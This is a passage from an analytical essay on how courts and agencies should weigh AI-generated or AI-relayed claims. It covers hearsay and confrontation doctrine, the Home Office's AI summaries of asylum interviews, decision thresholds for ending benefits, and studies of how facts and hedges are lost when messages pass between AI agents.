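The neighbour's former testimony would describe this theft, whereas a validation study describes how the tool usually performs. The study is more like an eye test, which shows whether she could have recognised a face at that distance but not whose face she saw. Its results also stop applying when the system changes. Roth suggests that programmers could testify before a scientific commission and return each time they update the software. That would bring the testing closer to former testimony, because experts would have questioned someone about the version in use.

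### Finding someone who will answer for the claim

A person or an organisation can also take responsibility for what the AI produced. Rule 801(d)(2) lets one side use an opposing party's own statements against it, since a party can hardly object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The rule also covers statements the party has adopted, statements by someone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements its agents or employees made about their work while employed.

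Some of these categories fit a chatbot badly because software is not a person or, legally, an employee. A court could more easily treat a chatbot's answers on a company's website as the company's own statements, or as statements the company adopted by publishing them.

A British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims took a similar approach to liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give refunds after travel, and it refused to pay. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the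 airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

*Moffatt* was about negligence, and the chatbot's answer would not have been hearsay under the American definition, because Moffatt was complaining that it was false, not offering it as true. The decision supports relying on a chatbot's answer only in the sense that a traveller can reasonably act on an airline's promise if the airline has to pay when the promise is wrong. That liability protects the traveller but doesn't make the answer more accurate.

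This protection works only against the organisation that answers for the claim. Air Canada could not have used the same chatbot's answer as proof against Moffatt by vouching for it. Nor can the detective fix the problem with the accusation against Cole by vouching for it. He doesn't know who took the van, and no payment from the police would make up for a wrongful prison sentence.

Adopting a claim adds to the evidence only if the person checks it first. Coleman says that to check an automated DNA report, an analyst would need time, access to the underlying information and the authority to overturn the result. Instead of just signing the report, the analyst must then either reject it or adopt it as the laboratory's work and take responsibility for it.

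When software can't be questioned, its programmer may be a poor substitute. New York's highest court has treated a programmer's testimony as an adequate way to examine a DNA program, according to Roth, who told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that this was "obviously inadequate". A programmer can explain in general terms how the program works, but may not know what results it gave on earlier runs, how those results would change under different assumptions or how much the validation studies cover. With systems that learn from data, the programmer may not know why the system gave a particular answer. Roth pointed out that engineers wouldn't accept a programmer's word in place of testing the software in a lift.

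### Roth's proposals for testing machines

Roth wants rules that give the other side the means to do this testing. She thinks it is "completely incoherent" to call machine output hearsay, which conflicts with Bellin's proposal. In her view, the hearsay rule exists to bring people into court, and a machine's answer would be no easier to test there. She opposes a general ban on complex or secret software because it would exclude accurate tools such as Google Earth.

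Besides extending Rule 702 to machines, she told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that she wanted five changes:

- The opponent gets access to the system for a meaningful period before trial.
- Courts admit a program's output only if independent researchers can obtain a licence to study it.
- Validation studies cover conditions like those in the case.
- The proponent discloses what the machine previously reported about the same case or sample.
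- Rule 806, which lets a party attack an absent declarant's credibility, also lets it attack a machine's, for example by showing that it gave inconsistent answers.

The fourth change matters most when a program picks from a list. Fingerprint software searches a database and returns the closest prints, and an analyst chooses among them. In 2004, a mistaken fingerprint match led American authorities to detain Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, over the Madrid train bombings. Roth notes that officials generally refuse to show defendants the other near matches. The faces ranked second to tenth in the facial recognition search could be the most useful evidence in the file for Cole, especially if one belonged to another former employee.

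Access to source code, the instructions that programmers write, is more contentious. Vendors say the code is a trade secret and that published descriptions of their methods are enough. Roth replies that a sound method can still contain coding mistakes, and that vendors can protect their property through licences and lawsuits without withholding evidence from a defendant. But she doesn't think the code is always necessary or sufficient. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and a defence lawyer might learn more from running the program with different inputs for a week than from reading them. This seems even more likely for a language model, because its answers depend mostly on billions of numbers set during training, not on readable instructions.

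Roth also considers requiring a second program to confirm the first. In *People v. Hillary*, a murder case in New York, STRmix and TrueAllele gave conflicting results on whether the defendant's DNA was in a sample. According to Roth, the prosecutor had looked around until she found a program that would include him as a contributor to the sample. A confirmation rule would have ended the case before trial. But Roth acknowledges that the second program may rest on the same faulty assumptions as the first.

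None of this helps a defendant who can't afford an expert to run the tests. Roth's later work therefore proposes that defendants have a right to consult experts and be able to use the state's own technology to look for evidence that clears them. These measures would be expensive in a minor case. It makes more sense to require the vendor to support independent testing once, and reserve individual testing for cases where the machine's answer is seriously in dispute.

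### The right to confront a machine accuser

The Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses can bar even a statement that fits a hearsay exception. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors at a man's trial for a stabbing played his wife's recorded statement to the police. She did not testify because of the marital privilege. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't use a "testimonial" statement, however reliable, unless the speaker is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

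The Court has never fully defined "testimonial". In later cases it asked whether the statement's main purpose was to establish past events for a prosecution or to do something else, such as get help in an emergency. The neighbour's answer to the detective is very probably testimonial. If she dies before Cole's lawyer can question her, the jury can't hear it, even if a judge would have admitted it under Rule 807. Her text to her sister probably isn't testimonial.

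*Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) applied this to laboratories. To prove that a substance was cocaine, prosecutors had submitted sworn certificates from analysts who did not testify. The Court held that the certificates were testimonial, so the defendant had a right to question the analysts. States can require defendants to say in advance whether they will exercise that right, and many defendants don't when the drug's identity isn't in dispute.

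In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested the drugs had left the laboratory. A substitute read her notes and testified to his own opinion. The Court held that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and those statements support it only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. It sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether her notes were testimonial.

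The Supreme Court has not decided whether a machine can be a witness. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) reports that lower courts have almost universally found no right to confront machine-generated evidence, unless it contains a human operator's testimonial statements. Those courts reasoned that machines aren't witnesses, that authentication deals with reliability, and that nobody can cross-examine a machine. The law could change. In 2025, Justice Alito called for the Court to reconsider *Crawford*, and Justice Gorsuch criticised the test based on a statement's main purpose.

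Coleman and Roth both think the lower courts' approach makes it too easy for the state to get around the right. If a laboratory replaces its analysts with machines, the defendant faces the same accusation but loses the people he could have questioned. Both compare this to the old English practice of convicting people on statements that officials had taken in private. At his treason trial, Sir Walter Raleigh demanded that the judges bring in his accuser, Lord Cobham, but they refused.

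They disagree about the remedy. Coleman argues that the prosecution must produce a live human witness or lose the evidence, even if the machine never errs. His main reason is dignity. A person on trial for his freedom should be able to face another person who will make the accusation or disavow it, and handing him a file of code doesn't give him that. Coleman would have judges choose the closest suitable witness by considering four things:

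- how involved the person was in producing this evidence
- how much they know about the technology
- how much of the process they can speak for
- how far they are responsible for it

In *Smith*, the substitute testified in place of an analyst who would have been a better witness. Coleman argues that his proposal differs because no better human witness to the machine's conclusion exists. But his witness may be unable to answer the most important questions. He accepts this, partly because the Court has already allowed testimony from witnesses with serious memory loss. He also says that making the witness admit ignorance in front of the jury has some value.

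For Roth, the right to confront is a right to test the accusation meaningfully. That might require things a courtroom can't offer, such as access to the program and its earlier outputs, and the chance for a defence expert to watch the test. But a programmer who had testified before a scientific commission might not need to appear in each case. Roth relies partly on *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), in which the Court allowed a child to testify by video and described the right's central concern as rigorous testing. In *Crawford*, however, the Court insisted that this testing be done by cross-examination. Roth argues that the decision didn't rule out requiring other methods where cross-examination is insufficient.

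For the match between Cole's licence photo and the petrol station picture, Coleman's approach might require a trained face examiner who had compared the pictures, could have rejected the match and would defend it in court. Roth's would let Cole's lawyer see the other candidates and run the software on faces the lawyer already knew. These tests are more likely than the examiner's testimony to reveal that the software fails on dark images, because the examiner might not know that it does. But if the examiner made the mistake, questioning her could reveal that she had seen the software's ranking before she looked at the faces. Coleman would allow courts to require both a witness and access to the machine, and Cole needs both in a case that rests largely on the match.

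## Weighing AI-relayed claims in agency decisions

Suppose Ruth receives disability benefits for a back injury. Her file is 300 pages long, so the caseworker reviewing her claim starts with an AI summary. One line reads, "Claimant has worked part-time at a garden centre since March." The only basis is a physiotherapist's note on page 212: "Hopes to go back to the garden centre part-time, maybe in March." Ruth doesn't have the job, but she may lose her benefits if the caseworker believes the summary.

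No hearsay rule stops the caseworker from considering that line. Agencies usually admit second-hand evidence and then decide how much weight to give it, so Ruth's protection depends on how well they make that decision.

### Why agencies admit hearsay

Section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act governs evidence in formal hearings before United States federal agencies. In the text published by govinfo, an agency may receive "any oral or documentary evidence", although it should exclude material that is irrelevant or repetitious. However, it can issue an order only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it. Parties may conduct whatever cross-examination is needed for a full disclosure of the facts. In claims for money or benefits, the agency can take evidence in writing if this doesn't prejudice any party.

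Agencies have practical reasons for this. They have no jury to shield from weak evidence, many claimants have no lawyer, and they hold many hearings. By 1971, Social Security was holding more than 20,000 disability hearings a year, and paying doctors to testify at all of them would have been expensive.

Courts review an agency's findings for substantial evidence, which the Supreme Court defined in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938) as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". They ask whether the agency could reasonably have decided as it did, so a court may uphold a decision that is wrong.

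Some courts used to require more than hearsay. In *Carroll v. Knickerbocker Ice Co.* (1916), a New York delivery man had told his wife and doctors that a 300-pound block of ice fell on him, but people who were there had seen no accident. New York's highest court threw out the award to his widow because only hearsay supported it. The court required at least a "residuum", or remainder, of evidence that an ordinary court would accept. According to USLegal, some states still have a version of this rule and will not uphold a finding based solely on hearsay, even if nobody objected to the hearsay.

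The residuum rule would help with AI-relayed claims by making the caseworker find something besides the summary before acting, but it is crude. It would reject a careful specialist's report that stood alone, yet admissible evidence that added almost nothing could satisfy it. Applied literally, it might even let an AI's own conclusion count as the required admissible evidence, because American courts generally don't treat machine output as hearsay.

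### What made the doctors' reports in Perales trustworthy

In *Richardson v. Perales*, which the Social Security Administration reprinted as *SSR 71-53c* (1971), the Supreme Court turned away from the older rule. Pedro Perales, a truck driver, hurt his back at work and claimed disability benefits. His surgeon found no slipped disc and later advised him to return to work. Another doctor, Max Morales, who had seen him more than 30 times, testified that he was permanently disabled.

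The agency relied on written reports from doctors who did not testify. One doctor, an orthopaedic surgeon, thought Perales was "obviously holding back" during the examination. The hearing examiner rejected the claim. The Fifth Circuit held that uncorroborated hearsay could not be substantial evidence when the claimant had objected to it and live witnesses had contradicted it.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that an examining doctor's written report could support a decision against a claimant who had not used his right to subpoena the doctor, even if all the live testimony favoured him. The Court gave nine reasons, several of which concern what the doctors had done:

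- Each had examined Perales in person, using accepted tests, and reported on matters within their own field.
- They had no apparent stake in the outcome, and wrote such reports as a matter of routine.
- Specialists in five fields had reached consistent results, each from a separate examination.
- Perales could read the reports before the hearing, and knew whom to subpoena if he disagreed.

The Court also noted that ordinary courts already accepted many medical reports. It mentioned the cost of live testimony but said this was not a controlling reason.

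Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought it was essential to cross-examine the doctors. He objected especially to the agency's medical adviser, who had testified about the reports without ever examining Perales. The trial judge had complained that using such an adviser would "pyramid hearsay". The majority answered that the adviser had mainly explained the reports and that he agreed with them.

An AI summary is more like the adviser than the surgeons. It depends on other people's observations, and Ruth can't subpoena the software. In *Browne v. Richardson*, a later court considered a report by a doctor who had only read a claimant's file. Mass Legal Services' note on the case, *Browne V. Richardson*, quotes the court as calling the report "hearsay based on hearsay", which could not be substantial evidence by itself.

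*Browne* is the best precedent for treating AI file summaries cautiously, though the comparison isn't exact. The doctor in that case gave a medical opinion, which takes expertise to assess, but anyone can check the line about Ruth's job by turning to page 212. Once the caseworker has done that, the physiotherapist's note is the evidence, and the summary has only helped the caseworker find it.

If five AI summaries agreed about the garden centre, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the specialists' agreement in *Perales*, because all five would be based on the same note.

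### Factors for deciding what a statement is worth

The Ninth Circuit's *Calhoun v. Bailar* (1980) turned the reasoning in *Perales* into a more general list of factors for weighing hearsay. James Calhoun, a supervisor at a San Francisco post office, lost his job for falsifying records of mail volume. Some of his subordinates had sworn that he told them or others to do it, but when they testified, all of them tried to take back at least part of their statements. One said she had been coerced into signing, and another refused to answer questions on cross-examination. The hearing examiner believed the earlier written statements.

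The court upheld the dismissal, largely because Calhoun had never objected to the statements. It expressly left open whether they would have been reliable enough if he had. It also suggested several matters to consider when weighing hearsay:

- whether the declarant was independent or might be biased, and what kind of statement it was
- whether the declarant signed and swore to it
- whether direct testimony contradicts it
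- whether the declarant could testify, and whether the objecting side tried to summon them
- if the declarant is unavailable, whether there is any other evidence
- how credible the declarant is, or the witness who reports the statement
- whether other evidence corroborates it

The summary of Ruth's file does badly on most of these questions. Nobody has signed it, Ruth will deny having a job, and no payroll record supports it. The question about other evidence probably matters most. In Calhoun's case, an examiner who disregarded the sworn statements would have lost the only evidence directly linking him to the false records, but Ruth's caseworker would lose nothing by disregarding the summary, because the original note is in the file.

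The court also warned that reliability matters more as hearsay becomes more central to the agency's case. A wrong date for one of Ruth's appointments may not affect her claim, but a false statement that she has a job could decide it.

England has gone further than the American federal courts in admitting hearsay. Section 1 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* prevents courts in civil proceedings from excluding evidence because it is hearsay. A party using hearsay must give the other side reasonable notice. If it doesn't, the evidence is still admissible, but the court can give it less weight or make the party pay costs. With the court's permission, the other side may call the person who made the statement and cross-examine them.

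The Act's definition of hearsay may also be wider than the American one. It covers a statement made "otherwise than by a person while giving oral evidence", and the Act defines a statement as any representation of fact or opinion, "however made". Read literally, those words could include a chatbot's text. But the Act defines the "original statement" as one made by a person with personal knowledge of the fact, or by the person whose opinion it is, and a chatbot's text is neither.

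Section 4 lists six considerations that a court may use to estimate weight. They suit Ruth's summary surprisingly well.

| Factor in section 4 | The line about Ruth's job |
|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have produced the maker of the original statement | The office can open page 212 and call the physiotherapist, so it has little excuse for relying on the summary |
| Whether the original statement was made at the time of the events | The physiotherapist wrote the note at the appointment, which makes the note more reliable but not the summary |
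| Whether there is multiple hearsay | Ruth spoke, the physiotherapist wrote it down and the AI reworded it |
| Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | The physiotherapist had no obvious motive, but someone may have written a prompt asking for signs of undeclared work |
| Whether the original statement was edited, collaborative or made for a particular purpose | The note recorded treatment, not employment, and the AI then edited out "hopes" and "maybe" |
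| Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation | The office would invite this suspicion if it relied on the summary but refused to show Ruth the note |

If nothing in the file mentions a garden centre, there is no original statement to assess, and the line deserves no weight.

The Act applies only where the strict rules of evidence do, which excludes many tribunals, but its factors are still useful elsewhere. The Chief Coroner's *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014) suggests that coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, may use them. It also notes that a document can carry considerable weight even if its author is unknown. This is a good reason not to reject a claim merely because its origin is unclear. However, an AI summary usually has a source that someone can read, while a letter of unknown origin may be the only evidence of what happened.

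*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses an immigration tribunal case in which one issue was how much weight to give a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated.

### Whether decision-makers discount hearsay and AI output

Admitting weak evidence does less harm if people give it less weight, and experiments suggest that mock jurors often give hearsay less weight. *A Preliminary Empirical Enquiry Concerning the Prohibition of Hearsay Evidence in American Courts* (Landsman and Rakos, 1991) varied the strength of the hearsay in a simulated criminal trial and found no significant effect on verdicts. *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (Miene, Park and Borgida, 1992) found that an eyewitness's testimony influenced mock jurors more than a second-hand account did.

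These results weaken the argument that jurors accept hearsay uncritically. They don't show that jurors discount it by the right amount, since ignoring a reliable statement is also a mistake. Mock jurors usually know when they are hearing a second-hand account, because the witness says something like "she told me". The line about Ruth's job includes no such phrase, so a caseworker may not realise there is anything to discount.

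Telling people to ignore evidence works less well than keeping it from them. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies. Inadmissible evidence tended to shift verdicts toward the side it favored, even when judges told jurors to disregard it. Jurors seemed more likely to comply if the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

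The most relevant experiments on AI advice used public officials. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Three studies, including one with 1,345 civil servants, found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In one of the other studies, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whatever its source.

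The civil servants may have been unusually wary because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an official who trusts an untested tool as much as a human expert probably trusts it too much.

A specific warning can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers, though some still accepted its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Users can also allow for a bias they expect, as they did with flattering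 chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

An office can't rely on the AI to express doubt in the right places, because the model may misread a note without detecting the error. A warning next to a specific claim is more useful than a banner saying that AI can make mistakes. For example, Ruth's caseworker could see "The file contains no employment record" next to the line about Ruth's job.

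These experiments support keeping a claim from the decision-maker when it could decide the case and the office can easily get the original. The office could do this without a formal rule of exclusion, for example by having the caseworker read the important records before seeing the summary. If the original no longer exists, admitting the AI's version with a warning about its likely fault makes more sense. For example, someone reading a transcript of a destroyed recording should know how often the software makes mistakes with the speaker's accent.

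### AI summaries in British asylum cases

The Home Office, the UK ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. An interview transcript can exceed 50 pages and is often central to the claim. A summary that omits one beating or confuses two dates could make a consistent account look doubtful.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of this tool in 2024. Caseworkers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction in time. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool.

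That comparison is weak evidence of how much harm a bad summary could do. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers decided with summaries that had passed this review.

The sample was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and reviewers checked only some of the decisions. A later report on the asylum system, covered by the Electronic Immigration Network, cited a 42% rate of significant or fail errors in a May 2025 sample. If the pilot decisions had a similar error rate, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 11 percentage points even if reviewers had checked every decision. The tool could have caused about one extra error in every twelve decisions without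 the comparison reliably detecting it.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed there. The campaign group Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of all summaries, but this assumes the tool handled around 70,000 cases in those months. The Home Office has not published the number of cases.

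The earlier error rate of 9% and the newer rate of 22% don't measure the same thing. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists separately score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score for this doesn't make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, so the newer figure may miss some omissions that would have counted before. Illingworth also reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained.

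The government responds that people still make the decisions. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the tool was only an aid and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). Ministers have also said that caseworkers still read every document. If they read carefully, they can catch a bad summary. But Illingworth points out that the tool saves time by shortening their review of the transcript. They may not be skimming, since people can read faster when they already know the outline. The Home Office could check how carefully they read by planting mistakes in some test summaries and counting how many caseworkers notice.

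In the pilot, caseworkers who doubted a summary could not easily trace the problem. To keep the tool simple, its designers had left out references to where each fact appeared in the transcript. Some caseworkers said this reduced the time the tool saved them. If the line about Ruth's job had a link to page 212, checking it might take ten seconds.

Asylum seekers can correct the transcript of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary, even though they have the best chance of noticing an error in it. In August 2026, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote that they "are not specifically told AI has been used". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* adds that the Home Office has not published the prompts and plans no independent audit. The group wants the tool suspended, so it has an interest in stressing the tool's faults, but these points rest on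 ministers' letters and replies to information requests.

The UK borders inspector may examine the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED story that the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for 2027. The inspector would not confirm which topics it was considering.

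### The right to answer a summary

In the United States, constitutional due process limits how the government can take away benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, and it stressed the chance to confront adverse witnesses where someone's honesty was at issue. In *Perales* the following year, the Court distinguished *Goldberg*, partly because the agency was refusing a new claim rather than ending a benefit, and partly because nobody had attacked the doctors' honesty.

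Ruth's case is closer to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned the end of disability payments. In the opinion reproduced by LSU Law, the government accepted that due process applied. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government. It did not require an oral hearing before payments stopped, but the agency already told people why it proposed to stop paying, let them see the evidence and let them reply in writing.

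Under that test, the argument for showing Ruth the summary is strong. She could lose the money she lives on, she knows whether she has a job, and sending her one more page costs almost nothing. If the office sends only the final decision, she may learn about the supposed job only after her payments have stopped.

A claimant needs a chance to respond to the evidence as well as to see it. *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare* concerned a Social Security claimant who had no opportunity to rebut a doctor's report. The judge at her hearing had relied heavily on the report, and the reviewing court found a violation of due process. The same objection should apply if a caseworker generates an AI summary after the hearing and relies on a claim that first appears there.

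Decisions that name their sources are easier to challenge. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) describes a Moroccan woman whom the United Kingdom refused asylum based on a supposed official note about her safety if she returned. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian federal judge found a "phantom" citation had undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status. Neither account establishes that AI invented the source. A judge can look for a document that a decision names, but an error in an unseen summary may influence the decision without leaving a reference to check.

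Official guidance points towards more openness. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test high-impact AI before using it. Where appropriate, agencies were also to give people affected by decisions made with such AI timely human review and a chance to appeal. A right to appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know that an AI summary contributed to the decision.

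The British government's AI Playbook, issued in February 2025, asks officials to understand AI's limitations and have the right assurance in place, but it is easier to ignore than a statute. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for its asylum tools. A legal opinion that the group commissioned concluded that this was likely unlawful. It also identified a possible breach of data protection law if asylum seekers can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal information. No court has ruled on those arguments.

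### How sure to be before ending a benefit

An agency weighs evidence to judge how likely a claim is to be true, but to decide whether to act, it also needs to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the office wrongly continues Ruth's payments, it loses money, some of which it may recover, but if it wrongly stops them, she may miss her rent and lose her home before winning an appeal.

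Suppose the office judges that wrongly ending a benefit is nine times as costly as wrongly continuing one. Let p be the probability that Ruth is no longer eligible, and let the cost of wrongly continuing be 1. The expected cost of stopping her payments is 9 × (1 − p), because stopping is a mistake only if she is still eligible. The expected cost of continuing is p. Stopping has the lower expected cost only if

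9 × (1 − p) < p, or p > 0.9.

The office should therefore be more than 90% confident before it stops her payments. The threshold would be 80% if wrongly ending the benefit were only four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and 95% if it were 19 times as bad. The ratio is a judgement about values, so senior officials should set it openly instead of leaving each caseworker to guess.

The usual legal standard is much lower. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court read section 556(d) as requiring a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. A threshold of 50% minimises the expected harm if the two mistakes are equally bad. An agency may not be free to change the standard of proof in a hearing, but it can often decide how much to investigate before it proposes to end a benefit, and it could use the 90% threshold at that stage.

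A tool's average accuracy is not the probability that a particular claim is true. The Home Office's specialists kept 91% of the pilot summaries, but this doesn't make each statement in them 91% likely to be right, because a bad summary may contain only one wrong statement among many. The probability that a claim is true also depends on how common the alleged problem is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 people receiving Ruth's benefit have a job they haven't reported. The tool flags 45 of those 50. It also misreads the files of 2% of the other 950 people, and wrongly flags those 19 people. Of the 64 people it flags, 45, or about 70%, have an unreported job. That is impressive for such a rare problem, but well short of 90%.

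If the office stopped all 64 flagged payments, it would make 19 mistakes at a cost of 9 each, or 171 in total. If it ignored every flag, it would wrongly continue 45 payments at a cost of 1 each, or 45 in total. Acting on the flags alone would therefore be nearly four times as costly as not having the tool.

The office can also check the flagged cases before deciding. If a check always revealed the truth, the office would avoid wrongly continuing those 45 payments without wrongly ending any others. Over 64 checks, that is about 0.7 errors avoided per check. If wrongly continuing a benefit costs £1,000 on average, a check is worth doing if it costs up to about £700. Opening Ruth's file at page 212 and phoning her costs far less.

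Imperfect evidence can be enough if it is independent. At 70%, the odds that a flagged person has an unreported job are 45 to 19, or about 2.4 to 1. The 90% threshold corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the office needs further evidence about four times as likely to appear if the person has a job as if they don't. A matching payroll record would easily provide that, but a second AI summary would not, because it relies on the same file as the first.

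The threshold should be lower when the action does less harm. At 70%, or even at 20%, the office could reasonably ask Ruth whether she has started work. The letter should quote both the physiotherapist's note and the summary, so she can see where the mistake came from.

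## Relying on claims passed between AI agents

Ruth's caseworker can catch the mistake in the summary by opening page 212. But when one AI agent acts on another's message, nobody checks the source unless the pipeline's designers have arranged for it.

Suppose a dairy that runs three AI agents has its cheese tested for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people. The laboratory emails, "Quick test positive for listeria in batch 7. The swab may have touched a dirty surface, so we're retesting." The first agent summarizes this as "Possible listeria in batch 7, retest under way." The second agent has to mark the batch as either "safe" or "contaminated" in the stock system, and picks "contaminated". The third agent, which clears out contaminated stock, orders the destruction of 4,000 cheeses.

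No agent did anything obviously wrong. The summary included the laboratory's doubt, but the stock system had no place to record it, so the agent that ordered the destruction never saw it.

### Where a guess becomes a premise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain why this happens so easily. An agent may find two options almost equally likely but usually passes on only its choice, so the next agent can't tell a near-tie from a confident decision. A tidy format can make this worse, because a completed database field looks as though someone has checked it. In their tests, every model was less overconfident when it also received some signal of the earlier uncertainty.

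Doubt can also disappear from ordinary prose. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) describe a system in which one agent interviews a researcher, another turns the interview into structured notes, and a third answers readers' questions from the notes. "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy". When they processed one interview ten times, a limitation that the researcher had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten sets of notes. When asked about something the notes didn't cover, the third agent made up an answer 31% of the time, so it could replace a detail missing from the notes with an invented one. They tested the system on only five computer science papers, so these rates are rough.

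Under Rule 805, a judge would examine each layer in turn, as the clerk did with the "approved" invoice. In a pipeline, it makes sense to start with the layer where a description becomes a database field, a setting or a command, as with the word "contaminated" at the dairy, because the next agent will probably act on it without questioning it.

### What a hundred handoffs did to a news story

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied longer chains with a version of the telephone game, in which people whisper a message down a line. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They gave the story to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, which saw only that message, received the same request, and so on for 100 handoffs. A final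 step rewrote the message for a human reader. They ran the chain 100 times.

Of the 26 details tracked from the story, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came within the first 20 handoffs. The message shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, and the final rewrite restored almost none of the lost details.

The city's name survived in every run, and the city council survived in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time and the 6–3 vote 30%. Percentages, quotations, opinions and hedges each survived less than 25% of the time. Half of the hedges were gone after one handoff.

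Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that this makes claims look more certain, because a hedge can vanish while the statement it qualified remains. The library story is weak evidence for this. It contained only two hedges, one of them a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and the tracked opinions disappeared just as fast as the hedges. A reader may often have lost the whole objection instead of seeing it stated as fact.

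Their next experiment measured certainty directly. They wrote ten texts that stated the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight in tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is absolute certainty, the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 handoffs, they all settled near 4.4. The cautious texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the confident ones lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

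So relaying made cautious claims sound more certain, but it also toned down overconfident ones. The larger problem for someone at the end of the chain is that tone is no longer a good guide to the evidence, because a speculation and a well-supported finding can sound equally sure.

In a follow-up for each kind of text, about 200 people read either an original or a relayed version. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, against 42% for the relayed one. Readers of the relayed story did sense that it lacked information, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. Readers of the sweetener texts, however, found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative (4.4 against 3.8 out of 7) or assertive (4.3 against 3.4). People seem better at noticing missing facts than a change in certainty.

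Messages also lost differing views as agents relayed them. A text on data privacy described three views and attributed each to people who held it. After 100 handoffs, the messages retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off.

The final rewrite for a human can also distort a message. A post about changing jobs, written to sound anxious, still read as anxious in 96% of the chains after 100 handoffs between agents. After the rewrite, that fell to 27%, and most of the others had turned hopeful. Someone who checked only the messages between agents would have missed the change.

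### Why another relay lost almost nothing

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found very little loss when a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, relayed messages. Each test message contained 12 facts, such as a person's role, a deadline or a prohibition, and each agent had to pass on the complete message. After six handoffs, DeepSeek-v4-flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

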